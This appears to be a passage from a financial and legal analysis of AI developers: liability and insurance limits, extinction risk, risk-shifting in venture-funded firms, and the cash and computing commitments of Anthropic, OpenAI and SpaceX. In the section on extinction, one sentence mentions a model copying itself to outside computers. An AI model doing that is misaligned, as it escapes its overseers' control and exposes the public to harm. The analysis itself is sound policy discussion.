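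An insurer with no competitors would not have to lower its standards to win business. But if its customers owned it, they might prefer low premiums to strict inspections. It would also have no record of AI catastrophes on which to base its prices. Unless it could tell whether a precaution cut the chance of a catastrophe from 2 to 1 per cent or only from 2 to 1.9 per cent, it might reward the wrong precautions with lower premiums.

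The law could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets. Trout cites theoretical work that favours an asset minimum when a firm mainly controls how likely an accident is, and insurance when it mainly controls how much damage an accident does. In the example, the minimum would have to be $50 billion, five times what the firm has. An asset minimum might improve safety mostly by keeping small developers out, much as the Texas rule moved drilling to larger producers.

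### What Anthropic told investors about its insurance

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, and potentially not even "the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. The company adds that it may be unable to insure some AI-related liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all, and that its existing policies may not cover all the harm from misuse of its models or from the models' own behaviour.

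Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by disappointed investors. The warning therefore does not prove what insurers would refuse to cover, but insurers' filings also suggest that they are reluctant to cover AI. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that by mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 American states. Some AI-specific policies exclude systems that the policyholder cannot explain, which might rule out most large models.

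Ordinary lawsuits have already cost more than insurance will pay. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance did not fully cover Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) reports that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks in 2025, although the figure is disputed. Both companies were considering using investors' money to settle claims. Their owners have a reason to avoid such lawsuits because they could lose that money, but damages beyond what the company has would not add to that reason.

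Sellers also reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without a set limit. The company's assets still limit what it can pay. After a disaster, those holding these promises might compete for the same money with injured bystanders, who would have had no chance to negotiate a promise of their own.

### When the owners would die too

Liability can do nothing about a disaster that kills everyone, because there would be no victims to sue, no courts to award damages and no owners to pay them. Abolishing limited liability would not help, since the owners whose personal assets it put at risk would be dead too. Insurance would fail because neither insurers nor claimants would survive.

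Owners and managers have a strong reason to avoid a disaster that kills everyone, since they would die too. But they would receive much of the gain from taking the risk, while almost all the deaths would be other people's. Suppose an executive would make $1 billion by releasing a model without a test, and would accept up to a 1 per cent chance of dying for that sum. If the untested model had a 0.9 per cent chance of killing everyone, the executive would release it. In a world of about 8 billion people, that release would cause about 72 million deaths on average.

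An executive who cared even slightly about strangers would accept far less risk. If the executive valued each stranger's life at a millionth of their own, the lives of 8 billion strangers would together count 8,000 times as much as the executive's own. The largest acceptable chance of extinction would fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 800,000. Askell and colleagues point out that people who care about others run technology companies and work for them, so assuming that a company wants only profit is a kind of worst case. When the risk is extinction, concern for others may matter more than the company's finances.

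Financial distress could still affect the decision, because the executive might gain more from releasing the model if that would save the company from bankruptcy, and so might accept a higher chance of death. But people can take such a risk without being insolvent or even short of money.

The decision depends most on how likely the executive thinks extinction is, an estimate that nobody could correct after an extinction. A selfish executive who thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000 will release the model, while one who thinks it is 1 in 20 will not.

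The people deciding may also be unusually optimistic. Trout describes overconfidence as common in young industries with many start-ups. People who think the danger is very high may refuse to work for a developer or may resign, leaving more optimistic people to decide. If ten developers could each build the same dangerous model and nine decided against it, the tenth would still determine whether it was built.

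Yet some people in the industry have given high estimates of the risk. Trout cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who in 2023 put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that in 2026 an Anthropic researcher put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10 per cent.

The people who gave these estimates may still be unwilling to gamble with their lives. Someone who expects others to build the technology anyway may think that the chance of extinction is 20 per cent if their own company stops and 19 per cent if it continues, which would make continuing the safer choice. Any decision should be judged by how much it changes the odds, and readers cannot infer this from a public estimate of the total risk. They also cannot infer whether the same person thinks a particular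 two-month test would make any difference.

Liability for smaller disasters may still help indirectly. Trout expects precautions against these disasters to reduce the risk of extinction too, to the extent that the two dangers have similar causes. For example, a test that stops a model from copying itself to outside computers might prevent both an expensive crime and a much worse disaster.

He also suggests that the government could charge developers a premium for disasters that no commercial insurer can cover. For extinction, the premium would in effect be a tax on the risk, and the money could pay for safety work. Developers would pay it before any disaster happened, so it could influence decisions that liability cannot. But the government would have to estimate the odds itself to set the premium, and, like the developers, it would have no past extinctions to base its estimate on.

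## Evidence from venture-funded firms

Young technology firms often lose money for years, but most of them owe little, so they have little borrowed money to gamble with. Many instead get their money from venture capital funds, which raise it from large institutions and buy shares in a range of start-ups. A venture fund expects most of these companies to disappoint and a few to make up for the rest. A fund that puts $10 million into each of ten companies triples its money if nine become worthless and the tenth returns thirty times the investment.

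Venture investors usually provide money in stages. A start-up might get $5 million to build a prototype and another $20 million if the prototype works. Like a short-term loan, this lets the investor reassess the firm before investing more, but the investor cannot demand the first $5 million back. Most investors also take preferred shares, which carry a liquidation preference and which they can convert into ordinary shares if the firm does well.

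### When founders want the gamble

Suppose the investors in a start-up have a liquidation preference of $100 million, and the founders hold the ordinary shares. A larger company offers $90 million for the firm, all of which would go to the investors. The founders could refuse the offer and launch a new product, which has a 20 per cent chance of making the firm worth $300 million and will otherwise leave it worth $20 million.

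The firm would be worth $76 million on average with the product, which is $14 million less than the sale would bring. But the founders would get nothing from the sale. With the investors limited to their $100 million, the founders would keep $200 million if the product succeeded, so the product would be worth $40 million on average to the founders and $36 million to the investors. The preference has the same effect on this choice as a $100 million debt.

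The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Trados Inc. Shareholder Litigation* (2013) arose from a sale of this kind. Trados sold itself for $60 million in 2005, when its preferred shareholders were entitled to $57.9 million before ordinary shareholders received anything. The board had adopted a plan that paid managers for completing a sale even if ordinary shareholders got nothing. The managers took the first $7.8 million, the preferred shareholders received the remaining $52.2 million, and the ordinary shareholders received nothing. Without the plan, the ordinary shareholders would have received $2.1 million. Such a plan gives managers who hold ordinary shares a reason to accept a sale they would otherwise resist.

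The plaintiff argued that the board should have kept Trados going for the ordinary shareholders' benefit. According to the legal site Justia, the court found the sale fair because the ordinary shares had no economic value beforehand. The option argument implies that such shares have value whenever the firm has a real chance of becoming worth more than the liquidation preference, so the court was in effect judging that Trados had almost no chance of this. Financier Worldwide's *Delaware Court of Chancery discusses 'exit rights' in venture-backed companies* gives the example of a firm with a new product that has a 10 per cent chance of success. The ordinary shareholders would want to pursue it, in effect with the preferred shareholders' money.

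According to Sanga and Talley's *Don't Go Chasing Waterfalls* (2021), the case led to a rule that boards must put ordinary shareholders' interests first and treat preferred shareholders as people with contractual rights. A board that followed this rule strictly in the example would refuse the $90 million, even though refusing would leave the firm as a whole worse off. The 1991 Delaware ruling on companies near insolvency instead told directors to consider the whole enterprise.

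### What conversion changes

The right to convert makes the gamble less attractive to founders, because they must share the winnings. Suppose the investors can exchange their preferred shares for 60 per cent of the ordinary shares. If the product succeeds, they convert and take $180 million instead of $100 million. The table compares the average amounts in millions of dollars and adds a better offer of $130 million.

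| | Sale at 90 | Sale at 130 | New product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders, if investors cannot convert | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| Founders, if investors can convert | 0 | 30 | 24 |
| Investors, if they cannot convert | 90 | 100 | 36 |
| Investors, if they can convert | 90 | 100 | 52 |

The founders would accept a $130 million offer only with conversion. Even with conversion, they prefer the product to a $90 million sale that leaves them with nothing.

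Richard Green showed in 1984 that convertible debt can completely remove the incentive to shift risk. François, Hübner and Papageorgiou point out in *A Dynamic Model of Risk-Shifting Incentives with Convertible Debt* (2009) that his result holds in a single-period setting. But founders can change course long after agreeing the terms, and terms that suited a firm worth $150 million may not restrain its founders once it is worth $60 million.

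Letting lenders share in a firm's gains can also discourage shareholders from taking on good projects. *Convertible Debt and Investment Incentives* found that convertible debt reduces overinvestment but can worsen underinvestment when a firm's existing assets are more valuable and its dividends are tightly restricted.

### When investors want the gamble

Investors can also want more risk than founders do. Suppose the same start-up does well and receives an offer of $200 million. The investors would convert and take $120 million, leaving $80 million for the founders. The firm could instead expand very fast, with a 10 per cent chance of being worth $3 billion and a 90 per cent chance of being worth nothing.

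Expansion is worth an average of $180 million to the investors and $120 million to the founders, which is more than either group would get by accepting the offer. But the founders would have a 90 per cent chance of losing the $80 million they could have today, and many people would take the money. A fund that made thirty independent bets like this would have a 96 per cent chance of winning at least one.

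Broughman and Wansley (2023), in *Risk-Seeking Governance*, argue that venture investors strike an unspoken bargain with cautious founders. The founders pursue the risky strategy, and in return the investors let them sell some of their shares early, let them keep their jobs if the firm struggles, and ease the consequences for them if it fails. If the founders in the example first sold $20 million of their shares, they would be rich even if the firm failed.

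Under Broughman and Wansley's theory, liquidation preferences encourage founders to aim high, because a modest sale pays them little. The older view is that preferences help investors pick good founders, because only confident ones will accept them. Broughman and Wansley offer their theory partly to explain why founders now keep control of their firms for longer. They acknowledge that competition between funds for popular founders could also explain this, but they doubt it is the full explanation.

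If they are right, a start-up may take large risks even when it has plenty of money and is in no danger of failing soon. Part of the risk falls on people who had no say in the deal, such as employees and the public. Holding thirty companies limits investors' losses if one fails, but not if an accident damages all thirty.

### Cancer drugs that firms should have dropped

Some of the best evidence on how young firms treat a doubtful project comes from drug development. American regulators require three phases of human trials. Phase I mainly tests whether a drug is safe, Phase II tests whether it works, and Phase III repeats the test on a much larger group. By one estimate, the three phases cost large companies an average of $15 million, $24 million and $86 million respectively, in 2000 dollars.

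*Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) followed 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. It compared mature firms with young ones, defined as those with revenue of no more than $30 million a year. The young firms typically had only one or two drugs in development and none on the market. All the firms were listed on a stock exchange. The study left out 65 drugs that belonged to private firms, many of which were probably still funded by venture investors, so it provides only indirect evidence about venture-funded firms.

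Young firms moved 61 per cent of their drugs from Phase I to Phase II within two years, compared with 45 per cent at mature firms. But tumours shrank in 6 per cent of patients in the young firms' Phase II trials and in 12 per cent in the mature firms' trials. Young firms with at least $30 million in cash accounted for most of the difference.

| | Mature firms | Young firms with less cash | Young firms with more cash |
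|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs in Phase I | 139 | 55 | 41 |
| Moved to Phase II within two years | 63 (45%) | 28 (51%) | 31 (76%) |
| Of those, moved to Phase III within three years | 22 (35%) | 7 (25%) | 1 (3%) |

Guedj and Scharfstein found no sign that young firms' drugs would earn more if they succeeded, which could have justified accepting worse odds. The young firms' drugs were about as novel as the others, and allowing for novelty and market size did not change the result. The drugs that young firms brought to market averaged sales of $108 million in their third year, compared with $204 million for mature firms' drugs. The sales figures are weak evidence, because young firms launched only seven drugs and large companies have bigger sales forces.

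Guedj and Scharfstein conclude that managers of young firms are reluctant to abandon their only drug. That reluctance explains why so many weak drugs reached Phase II, but it doesn't fully explain the last column. If the firms with more cash had started with equally good drugs and only failed to drop the bad ones, the good ones would still have reached Phase III. About 16 per cent of mature firms' Phase I drugs reached Phase III in the time allowed. At that rate, the firms with more cash would have had six or seven drugs reach Phase III, but they had only one. Their drugs were probably worse from the start, or something else held them back later.

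*A Breath of Fresh Air?*, a study of more than 3,000 drug projects, stresses that firms choose which compounds to test, partly for commercial reasons, so their success rates reflect those choices as well as their skill at developing drugs. Guedj and Scharfstein's comparison is therefore better evidence that young firms with cash persist with weak projects than of how much they lose by doing so.

### Why more cash did not cure it

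These managers behaved much like the owners of an insolvent firm, even though their behaviour does not depend on debt. Guedj and Scharfstein explain it with a simple rule. Let p be the chance that Phase II succeeds, X the value of a success, I the cost of the trial and A what the firm could get for the drug if it stopped now. Shareholders want the trial if

pX − I ≥ A.

The manager wants it if

pX − I + b ≥ A,

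where b is what continuing is worth to the manager personally. A manager who knows one drug better than anyone else may lose most of that advantage when the firm drops it.

Suppose a drug trial costs $20 million and has a 10 per cent chance of a success worth $150 million. The trial loses $5 million on average, and the drug has no resale value. A manager who values continuing at $8 million will run the trial anyway if the firm has $50 million in the bank. If the firm has only $4 million, it must raise $16 million, but all its shares would be worth only $15 million once it had committed to the trial. Investors who understand the odds will refuse, and the firm will drop the drug.

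More cash therefore makes this kind of gamble easier. It would help a firm that was cutting good research for lack of money, but it also lets a manager fund a weak project without persuading anyone that it is worthwhile. Shareholders bear the loss, whereas in the standard account they gain from gambling.

Fear of losing their jobs often makes managers cautious, but it pushes them to take risks when the cautious choice is to give up the firm's only project. The head of an AI company with a single important model would face a similar choice if the model did badly in safety tests, although the company might also be able to test it further.

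These managers may instead have believed in their drugs. Guedj and Scharfstein note that b, the term for private benefit in their model, could represent optimism, and their data do not distinguish the two. Having an outside partner did not seem to help in either case. About five-eighths of the young firms' drugs had some kind of alliance, usually with a large drug company that helped pay for trials, but these drugs moved to Phase II about as often as the rest.

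Venture investors might be better at stopping weak drugs, because staged funding makes a manager ask for money before each trial. Guedj and Scharfstein suggest that this would work if the investors could judge the drugs. But staged funding could also lead to more trials of weak drugs if the investors wanted to sell shares to the public soon and having a drug in a later phase made the firm easier to sell. They cite work by Paul Gompers showing that young venture funds have a particular reason to hurry, because they need an early success to attract more money.

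### Venture funds that borrowed from the government

The usual theory of risk-shifting does apply when a venture fund itself borrows. Since 1958 the American government has lent to venture funds through the Small Business Investment Company programme. A fund can generally borrow two dollars for each dollar its investors put in. The loans have almost no covenants, and the interest rate does not rise if the fund gets into trouble. That rate has averaged only 0.8 percentage points more than the government pays on its ten-year debt.

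Denes (2017), in *When Do Firms Risk Shift?*, studied 500 of these funds and 22,789 investments. He counted a fund as distressed once the programme moved it to the Office of Liquidation for heavy losses or breaking the rules. Funds there could still invest, and the average fund stayed for more than seven years.

Distressed funds then backed weaker companies than before, relative to funds that were not distressed. These companies were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be in the worst of five credit classes, an increase of about a quarter. They had also grown more slowly and held fewer patents. The distressed funds bought ordinary shares more often, instead of preferred shares or debt. None of these changes appeared in the two years before the transfer, which suggests that the funds had not already started taking more risk.

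But most of the money went to companies the funds already owned. A failing fund presumably owns many failing companies, and its manager might keep supporting them out of loyalty or false hope. The best evidence against this explanation comes from investment firms that ran both a government-backed fund and a private one. When their private funds did badly, they mostly did not move towards riskier companies. The comparison is imperfect because Denes had to define distress differently for private funds, by their share of failed investments.

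His evidence on who gained is less convincing. For a small group of funds with listed shares, he reports that risky investments by distressed funds raised share values by 2.6 per cent. But that figure is relative to risky investments by healthier funds, which were linked to a fall of 2.6 per cent. The two cancel out, so shareholders of distressed funds seem to have been indifferent to the extra risk. The government lost about $8 million on the average liquidated fund with known losses, but a fund usually enters liquidation because it has already lost money.

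Even so, the study supports the view that lender control keeps many distressed companies from gambling. The government asked few questions, unlike the banks that lent to Gilje's oil companies, and the funds took more risk.

### When the next round looks doubtful

Start-ups that expect trouble raising money might save what they have or take a bold risk to impress investors. Chen (2025), in *Financing Risk and Entrepreneurial Activity*, notes that theory allows both and tests which happens at venture-funded American start-ups.

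Chen used a language model to score newspaper articles for signs that a firm might struggle to raise money later. Simpler models trained on those scores then rated 4.1 million articles about individual start-ups. Because a firm's own failures can frighten off investors, Chen relied on changes in the ratings that followed jumps in wider economic uncertainty, for example about oil prices or exchange rates. The main results cover firms that had raised money within the past eighteen months and so were probably not short of cash yet.

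Venture-funded firms became more cautious when their estimated chance of future funding trouble rose. When it rose by 10 percentage points, they obtained 8 per cent fewer patents, with breakthrough patents accounting for most of the decline, and their employment growth was about 20 per cent slower. Their chance of failing in a given quarter rose by 0.55 percentage points, an increase nearly three times the usual failure rate.

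Uncertainty may also have hurt start-ups in other ways, for example by making customers postpone purchases. Chen controlled for changes in economic conditions themselves, but that would not remove this effect. Still, the results don't fit well with the idea that founders generally respond to a funding shortage by taking bigger risks. They fit better with a financing constraint, except that firms made the cuts before the money ran out.

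### Whether a start-up short of cash should take long shots

Start-up founders often hear that a firm on course to run out of cash should make bets with very uncertain results. A common example is Fred Smith, who gambled the last of FedEx's money in Las Vegas. The theory supports this advice only when the firm must reach some threshold to survive and its present plan will fall short.

Suppose a firm has $6 million and spends $1 million a month. It has 36,000 users and gains 4,000 a month, so it will have 60,000 when its cash runs out. Investors will provide more money only if it has 100,000 by then. The firm could redesign its product, which has a 10 per cent chance of attracting 150,000 users and will otherwise leave it with 20,000. The redesign leads to only 33,000 users on average, but it gives the firm a 10 per cent chance of survival instead of none. If the investors wanted only 50,000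 users, the firm would be certain to survive under its present plan, and the redesign would reduce that chance to 10 per cent.

The firm may also have a third choice, which is to cut spending. If it could keep growing at the same rate on $375,000 a month, its cash would last sixteen months and it would reach 100,000 users without a gamble. Deep cuts would probably slow its growth, but a founder should compare the gamble with a smaller budget as well as with carrying on unchanged.

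Investors and founders may also disagree about whether the firm should gamble. Investors with a $100 million liquidation preference might prefer to close it and collect the remaining $6 million. The founders would get nothing from that, so they would rather try the redesign. A bet helps neither group if the firm runs out of cash before the result arrives.

The saying is mostly folklore as a description of what firms do. The young drug firms with less cash advanced fewer weak drugs than those with more, and Chen's start-ups became cautious when funding looked scarce. Chen's model suggests that this caution can be a mistake, because a firm that avoids bold projects may never reach the value that investors require. But stories like Smith's are a poor guide to the odds that a gamble will succeed, since few people retell the stories of founders who lost the last of their money and closed.

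### How far the comparison with borrowers goes

A loan contract sets the date on which a borrower defaults, but a start-up without fixed claims can double its runway by halving its spending. The start-up's owners also have more to lose, because if it closes with $20 million in the bank, that money belongs to them, whereas the owners of an insolvent borrower would get nothing.

Existing investors can add money too, and they have a better reason to do so than the shareholders of a heavily indebted firm, because no lenders collect first and those who provide the money can keep most of what it earns. Founders benefit less when investors hold a large liquidation preference. If investors have a claim to the first $100 million and the firm is worth $40 million, founders who spend a year raising its value to $60 million gain nothing from a sale. This resembles debt overhang, but the preference usually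 falls due only when the firm is sold or closed, so it does not force a default.

The comparison is closest when a firm has only a few months of cash left and its investors have refused to add more. The firm will then close on a fairly predictable date, and a manager whose career depends on its one project has little to lose by trying something desperate.

Start-ups that borrow, or that sign long equipment contracts as some AI developers have, become more like the textbook firm. They can no longer delay running out of cash just by spending less, and the lender or supplier bears some of the loss if a gamble fails.

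## What the accounts of AI developers show

Anthropic's figures are more reliable than OpenAI's because they come from its prospectus. OpenAI has not listed its shares, and most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from journalists' unnamed sources.

### Anthropic's cash, losses and debts

Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on 30 June 2026, according to its prospectus, as quoted by thezvi. Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only non-bank companies with larger reserves, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026).

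Anthropic's November share sale raised $81.3 billion from the public and $26 billion from a private placement, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Some of this went to banks and existing shareholders who were selling. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic had expected to keep $84.6 billion when it planned to sell fewer shares at about $74 each. At the final price of $83, it probably kept a little over $100 billion.

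Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, on revenue of $33.2 billion. Most of that loss used no cash. The company had raised money through notes convertible into shares. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains that the notes became more valuable as the company did, and that accounting rules count this increase as a loss. Charges of this kind made up $94.3 billion of the loss.

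Without them, Anthropic made an operating loss of about $1.3 billion. Its business still brought in more cash than it used, by about $3.9 billion in the first half of the year according to thezvi and $2.6 billion in the third quarter according to Tom's Hardware (2026).

Press accounts disagree about how much debt Anthropic has. CoinGape's *Anthropic Secures BB+ Credit Rating* reports that the company had no debt directly on its balance sheet at the end of June. The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026) reports $6.2 billion in convertible notes held by Amazon. The larger figure is more reliable because it comes from the public filing. Anthropic would not have to repay these notes in cash if Amazon exchanged them for shares, and thezvi treats that exchange as a foregone conclusion.

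The company can also borrow up to $15 billion from a group of banks and issue another $77 billion of convertible notes to Amazon, Broadcom and Google. So far, its ordinary debts are tiny compared with its cash.

The rating agency KBRA rated Anthropic BB+ in June, one step below investment grade, according to Hindustan Times (2026). Many pension funds and insurers are not allowed to buy bonds rated below investment grade. Bond investors expect similar ratings from the three largest agencies, which had not yet published any. CoinGape reports that KBRA's rating applied to about $4.4 billion of debt in one transaction, and that the agency had too little data to build a full financial model. The rating is therefore a rough guide, but it does not indicate that Anthropic is about to default.

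### Commitments of $900 billion

Bond investors worry mainly about what Anthropic has promised to buy. Its filing of 10 November lists $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion of this in the year to 30 September 2027. About $447.5 billion is due through 2030, according to Hindustan Times, and some payments extend to 2045. National Law Review reports a further $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements with no fixed amount.

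Earlier press reports gave much lower totals. According to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September listed at least $518 billion of spending over a decade, about 80 per cent of which Anthropic could not cancel or had to pay regardless of use. That figure covered six partners, and Anthropic has since signed more contracts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists the terms in the October filing. The table shows the main contracts that state an amount, in billions of dollars.

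| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (chip leases) | 161.2 | Five years from delivery | Only after a default |
| SpaceX | Up to 120.5 | 2029 | Yes, from early 2027, with 90 days' notice |
| Google | At least 114.5 | July 2033 | Only if Google breaks the contract |
| Amazon | At least 110 | April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | At least 44.9 | May 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract or does not deliver |
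| Nscale | Up to 44.6 | 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as late delivery |
| Lambda | About 41.3 | 2034 | Most of it, if Lambda does not secure a building in time |

### How far a commitment is like debt

If Anthropic spends less with Google than it promised, it must pay Google the difference, much as it would have to repay a loan. But a borrower has already received the lender's money, whereas Anthropic will receive computing capacity in return for each payment. Suppose it must pay $10 billion for capacity next year. If the capacity is worth $12 billion, the contract is an asset. If a glut of chips has cut its value to $6 billion, Anthropic is $4 billion worse off than it would be without the contract, much as if it owed a lender $4 billion. The debt-like part is

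B = P − M,

where P is what Anthropic still has to pay and M is what the capacity is worth, either to Anthropic or to someone who would take it over.

For now, B is probably small or even negative on most of the contracts. Anthropic told investors that its customers want more computing than it can supply, and it pays extra for short-term capacity when it runs out. But M depends on demand for AI, so a slump that cut Anthropic's sales would probably lower the price of chips too. The contracts would then become most like debt when the company was short of money.

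Jon Gray, the president of the investment firm Blackstone, thinks lenders are too pessimistic about the resale of AI chips. Observer's *Why Blackstone’s President Jon Gray Sees Compares A.I. Chips to Airplanes* (2026) reports that he compares them to the planes of Spirit Airlines, which cancelled all its flights in May. By November, a charter carrier had taken over one of the planes. The comparison is fair if one developer fails while its rivals still need chips. It is much less reassuring if several developers try to sell their chips at once in a slump, and chips also lose value as better ones appear.

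Anthropic might also renegotiate its payments. Amazon and Google own shares in it, so they would lose money as both shareholders and suppliers if they forced it into bankruptcy, and might prefer to be paid later. Suppliers that have borrowed to buy chips are less able to wait, because their own lenders expect to be paid.

Some commitments might lapse. Anthropic warned investors that its suppliers rely on outside financing, and that without it they might deliver capacity late or not at all. Nscale, for example, bills only for capacity it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. A credit squeeze could therefore reduce what Anthropic owes, but it would also leave the company with fewer chips than planned.

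If sales fell, Anthropic would have spare chips that it still had to pay for. Unless it could rent them out, using them for safety research would cost almost nothing extra, so a cash shortage would mainly threaten other safety spending.

### How large a shortfall Anthropic could survive

A simple calculation shows how much revenue Anthropic needs to meet the payments due by the end of 2030. It rests on these assumptions:

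- Anthropic starts on 1 October 2026 with $230 billion, made up of its cash and investments in June and about $100 billion from the share sale.
- It pays $447.5 billion for computing by 31 December 2030. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the first year and the rest in equal monthly amounts.
- Its suppliers deliver everything on time, and it buys no other capacity.
- It raises no new money, and tax and interest are zero.
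- Its other costs, such as wages and sales commissions, take 45 per cent of revenue.

The last figure comes from the third quarter of 2026, when revenue was $17.0 billion and operating costs were about $17.5 billion, including about $9.8 billion for computing. The remaining $7.7 billion is 45 per cent of revenue, but it probably includes pay in shares, which uses no cash. Companies usually exclude such pay from their "adjusted" operating margin, and Anthropic's adjusted margin was about 14 percentage points higher than its ordinary one. Its cash costs other than computing may therefore have been closer to 30 per cent of revenue.

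If k is the share of revenue that other costs take, the average yearly revenue Anthropic needs over these 4.25 years is

R = (447.5 − 230) / [4.25 × (1 − k)].

This is about $93 billion if k is 0.45 and $73 billion if k is 0.30. Anthropic's sales in October were running at $81 billion a year, so the answer depends on which cost figure is right. The table shows the cash Anthropic would have left at the end of 2030, in billions of dollars. A negative number is a shortfall.

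| Average yearly revenue | Other costs 45% | Other costs 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 40.5 (half October's pace) | −123 | −97 |
| 61 (three-quarters of October's pace) | −75 | −37 |
| 81 (October's pace) | −28 | 23 |
| 93 | 0 | 59 |
| 120 | 63 | 140 |
| 200 | 250 | 378 |

With the higher costs, Anthropic would run out of cash in about August 2030 if its sales stopped growing, and in about September 2029 if they halved immediately. Neither date is close, but sales could fall suddenly. Five customers provided roughly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers can leave whenever they like, as Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*. Losing those five would cut revenue to about the level in the table's second row.

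Understanding AI argues that Anthropic needs revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars a year to recoup its spending on computing. If the company were planning on an average of $200 billion, it could miss that target by a little over half and still pay its bills through 2030. Without the share sale, it would have needed an average of about $136 billion to do so, so the sale greatly reduced the risk of running out of money.

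Borrowing the full $77 billion through convertible notes would reduce the required average from $93 billion to about $60 billion. But some of this money might not be available when Anthropic needed it. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that Anthropic can draw on one credit facility from Amazon only as Amazon delivers computing capacity, and that the facility expires thirty months after the listing, which would be in May 2029.

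The calculation probably overstates the danger from a slump, because Anthropic could cut staff, renegotiate contracts or sell more shares before its cash ran out. But it also understates the danger by stopping at the end of 2030, when Anthropic would still have about $453 billion of commitments left. A company with no cash and payments that large still to make would be in serious trouble well before it missed a payment.

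### OpenAI's cash and its partners' debts

OpenAI uses cash much faster than Anthropic. CNA (2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI is on course to use $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. Tom's Hardware reports that the company originally expected to use $25 billion in 2026, and that it had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September.

Suppose OpenAI had exactly $100 billion then, used $15 billion in the last quarter of 2026 and raised nothing more. It would start 2027 with $85 billion and end it with $45 billion, enough for roughly another year at the same rate. But that plan depends on revenue tripling to $105 billion in 2027. If revenue only doubled to $70 billion and spending stayed as planned, OpenAI would use $75 billion that year and finish with $10 billion.

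Investors have also become harder to persuade. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI first sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, then reduced its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and had raised only about $15 billion. Despite the shortfall, a company that can raise $15 billion is not financially constrained in the usual sense.

OpenAI owes lenders little directly. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Backers Could Rack Up $100 Billion in Debt*, which summarises a Financial Times analysis from November 2025, reports that OpenAI had not used its $4 billion credit line. Its partners had borrowed instead, a strategy a senior OpenAI executive described as using "other people's balance sheets". SoftBank, Oracle and CoreWeave had borrowed at least $30 billion to invest in OpenAI or build data centres for it, and other companies relied on their OpenAI contracts to repay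 about $28 billion. Banks were discussing another $38 billion in loans.

At the time, OpenAI had agreed to buy about $1.4 trillion of computing over eight years. As with Anthropic, how much these commitments resemble debt depends on which contracts the company could cancel, and OpenAI has not published the terms. Based on the reported figures, running out of cash is a more immediate danger for OpenAI than owing lenders too much.

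### SpaceX and smaller developers

SpaceX, which owns xAI, has more conventional debts. All three main credit-rating agencies rated it investment grade after it listed its shares in June 2026, and it then sold $25 billion of bonds, according to The Business Times. The bonds fell so much when trading began that lenders were shocked. Investors were still willing to lend in November, when Apollo and Goldman Sachs increased a separate financing for SpaceX's purchase of Nvidia chips to about $44 billion.

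The fall in the price of SpaceX's bonds in June shows that new borrowing might cost the company more. It does not show that SpaceX was in distress, because a fall in a bond's price does not change what the borrower owes. A more specific risk is that SpaceX, which owns an AI developer, depends on money from a contract with a rival, Anthropic. At full delivery, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, but from early 2027 it can stop with 90 days' notice.

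Smaller developers can get into financial trouble much faster. Suppose one has $40 million in cash and earns $1 million a month. It pays $2 million a month in wages and $5 million a month for chips, under a contract with three years left. It will run out of money in less than seven months, or in eight if it halves its staff. If it could resell the chips for only half of what it pays, the contract would be a net liability of $90 million. Unless the rest of its business is worth more than $50 million, the developer is insolvent as well as short of cash.

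If the same developer rented its chips by the month, it could halve its staff and computing, and its money would then last sixteen months. The length of a start-up's chip contract can therefore matter as much as the amount of money it has raised.

### Who loses if Anthropic stops paying

Anthropic leases some of its chips from a company set up for that purpose. The company borrows money to buy the chips from Broadcom and repays its lenders with Anthropic's rent. Apollo (2026) announced the first such deal in June, for $35 billion, as the start of a programme that could also supply OpenAI. A $63 billion deal followed in October.

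Anthropic has guaranteed the rent, so it owes this money even though the loans are not its own. If it defaults and the chips are sold, Broadcom must cover any shortfall if the sale raises less than 72.5 per cent of what Anthropic still owes under the October leases. The table shows how this would work for each $100 owed. It assumes that the senior lenders, who collect first, are owed $72.50 and the junior lenders the other $27.50, and that nobody recovers anything more from Anthropic.

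| Chips sell for | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders get | Junior lenders get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | 72.50 | 17.50 |
| 60 | 12.50 | 72.50 | 0 |
| 30 | 42.50 | 72.50 | 0 |

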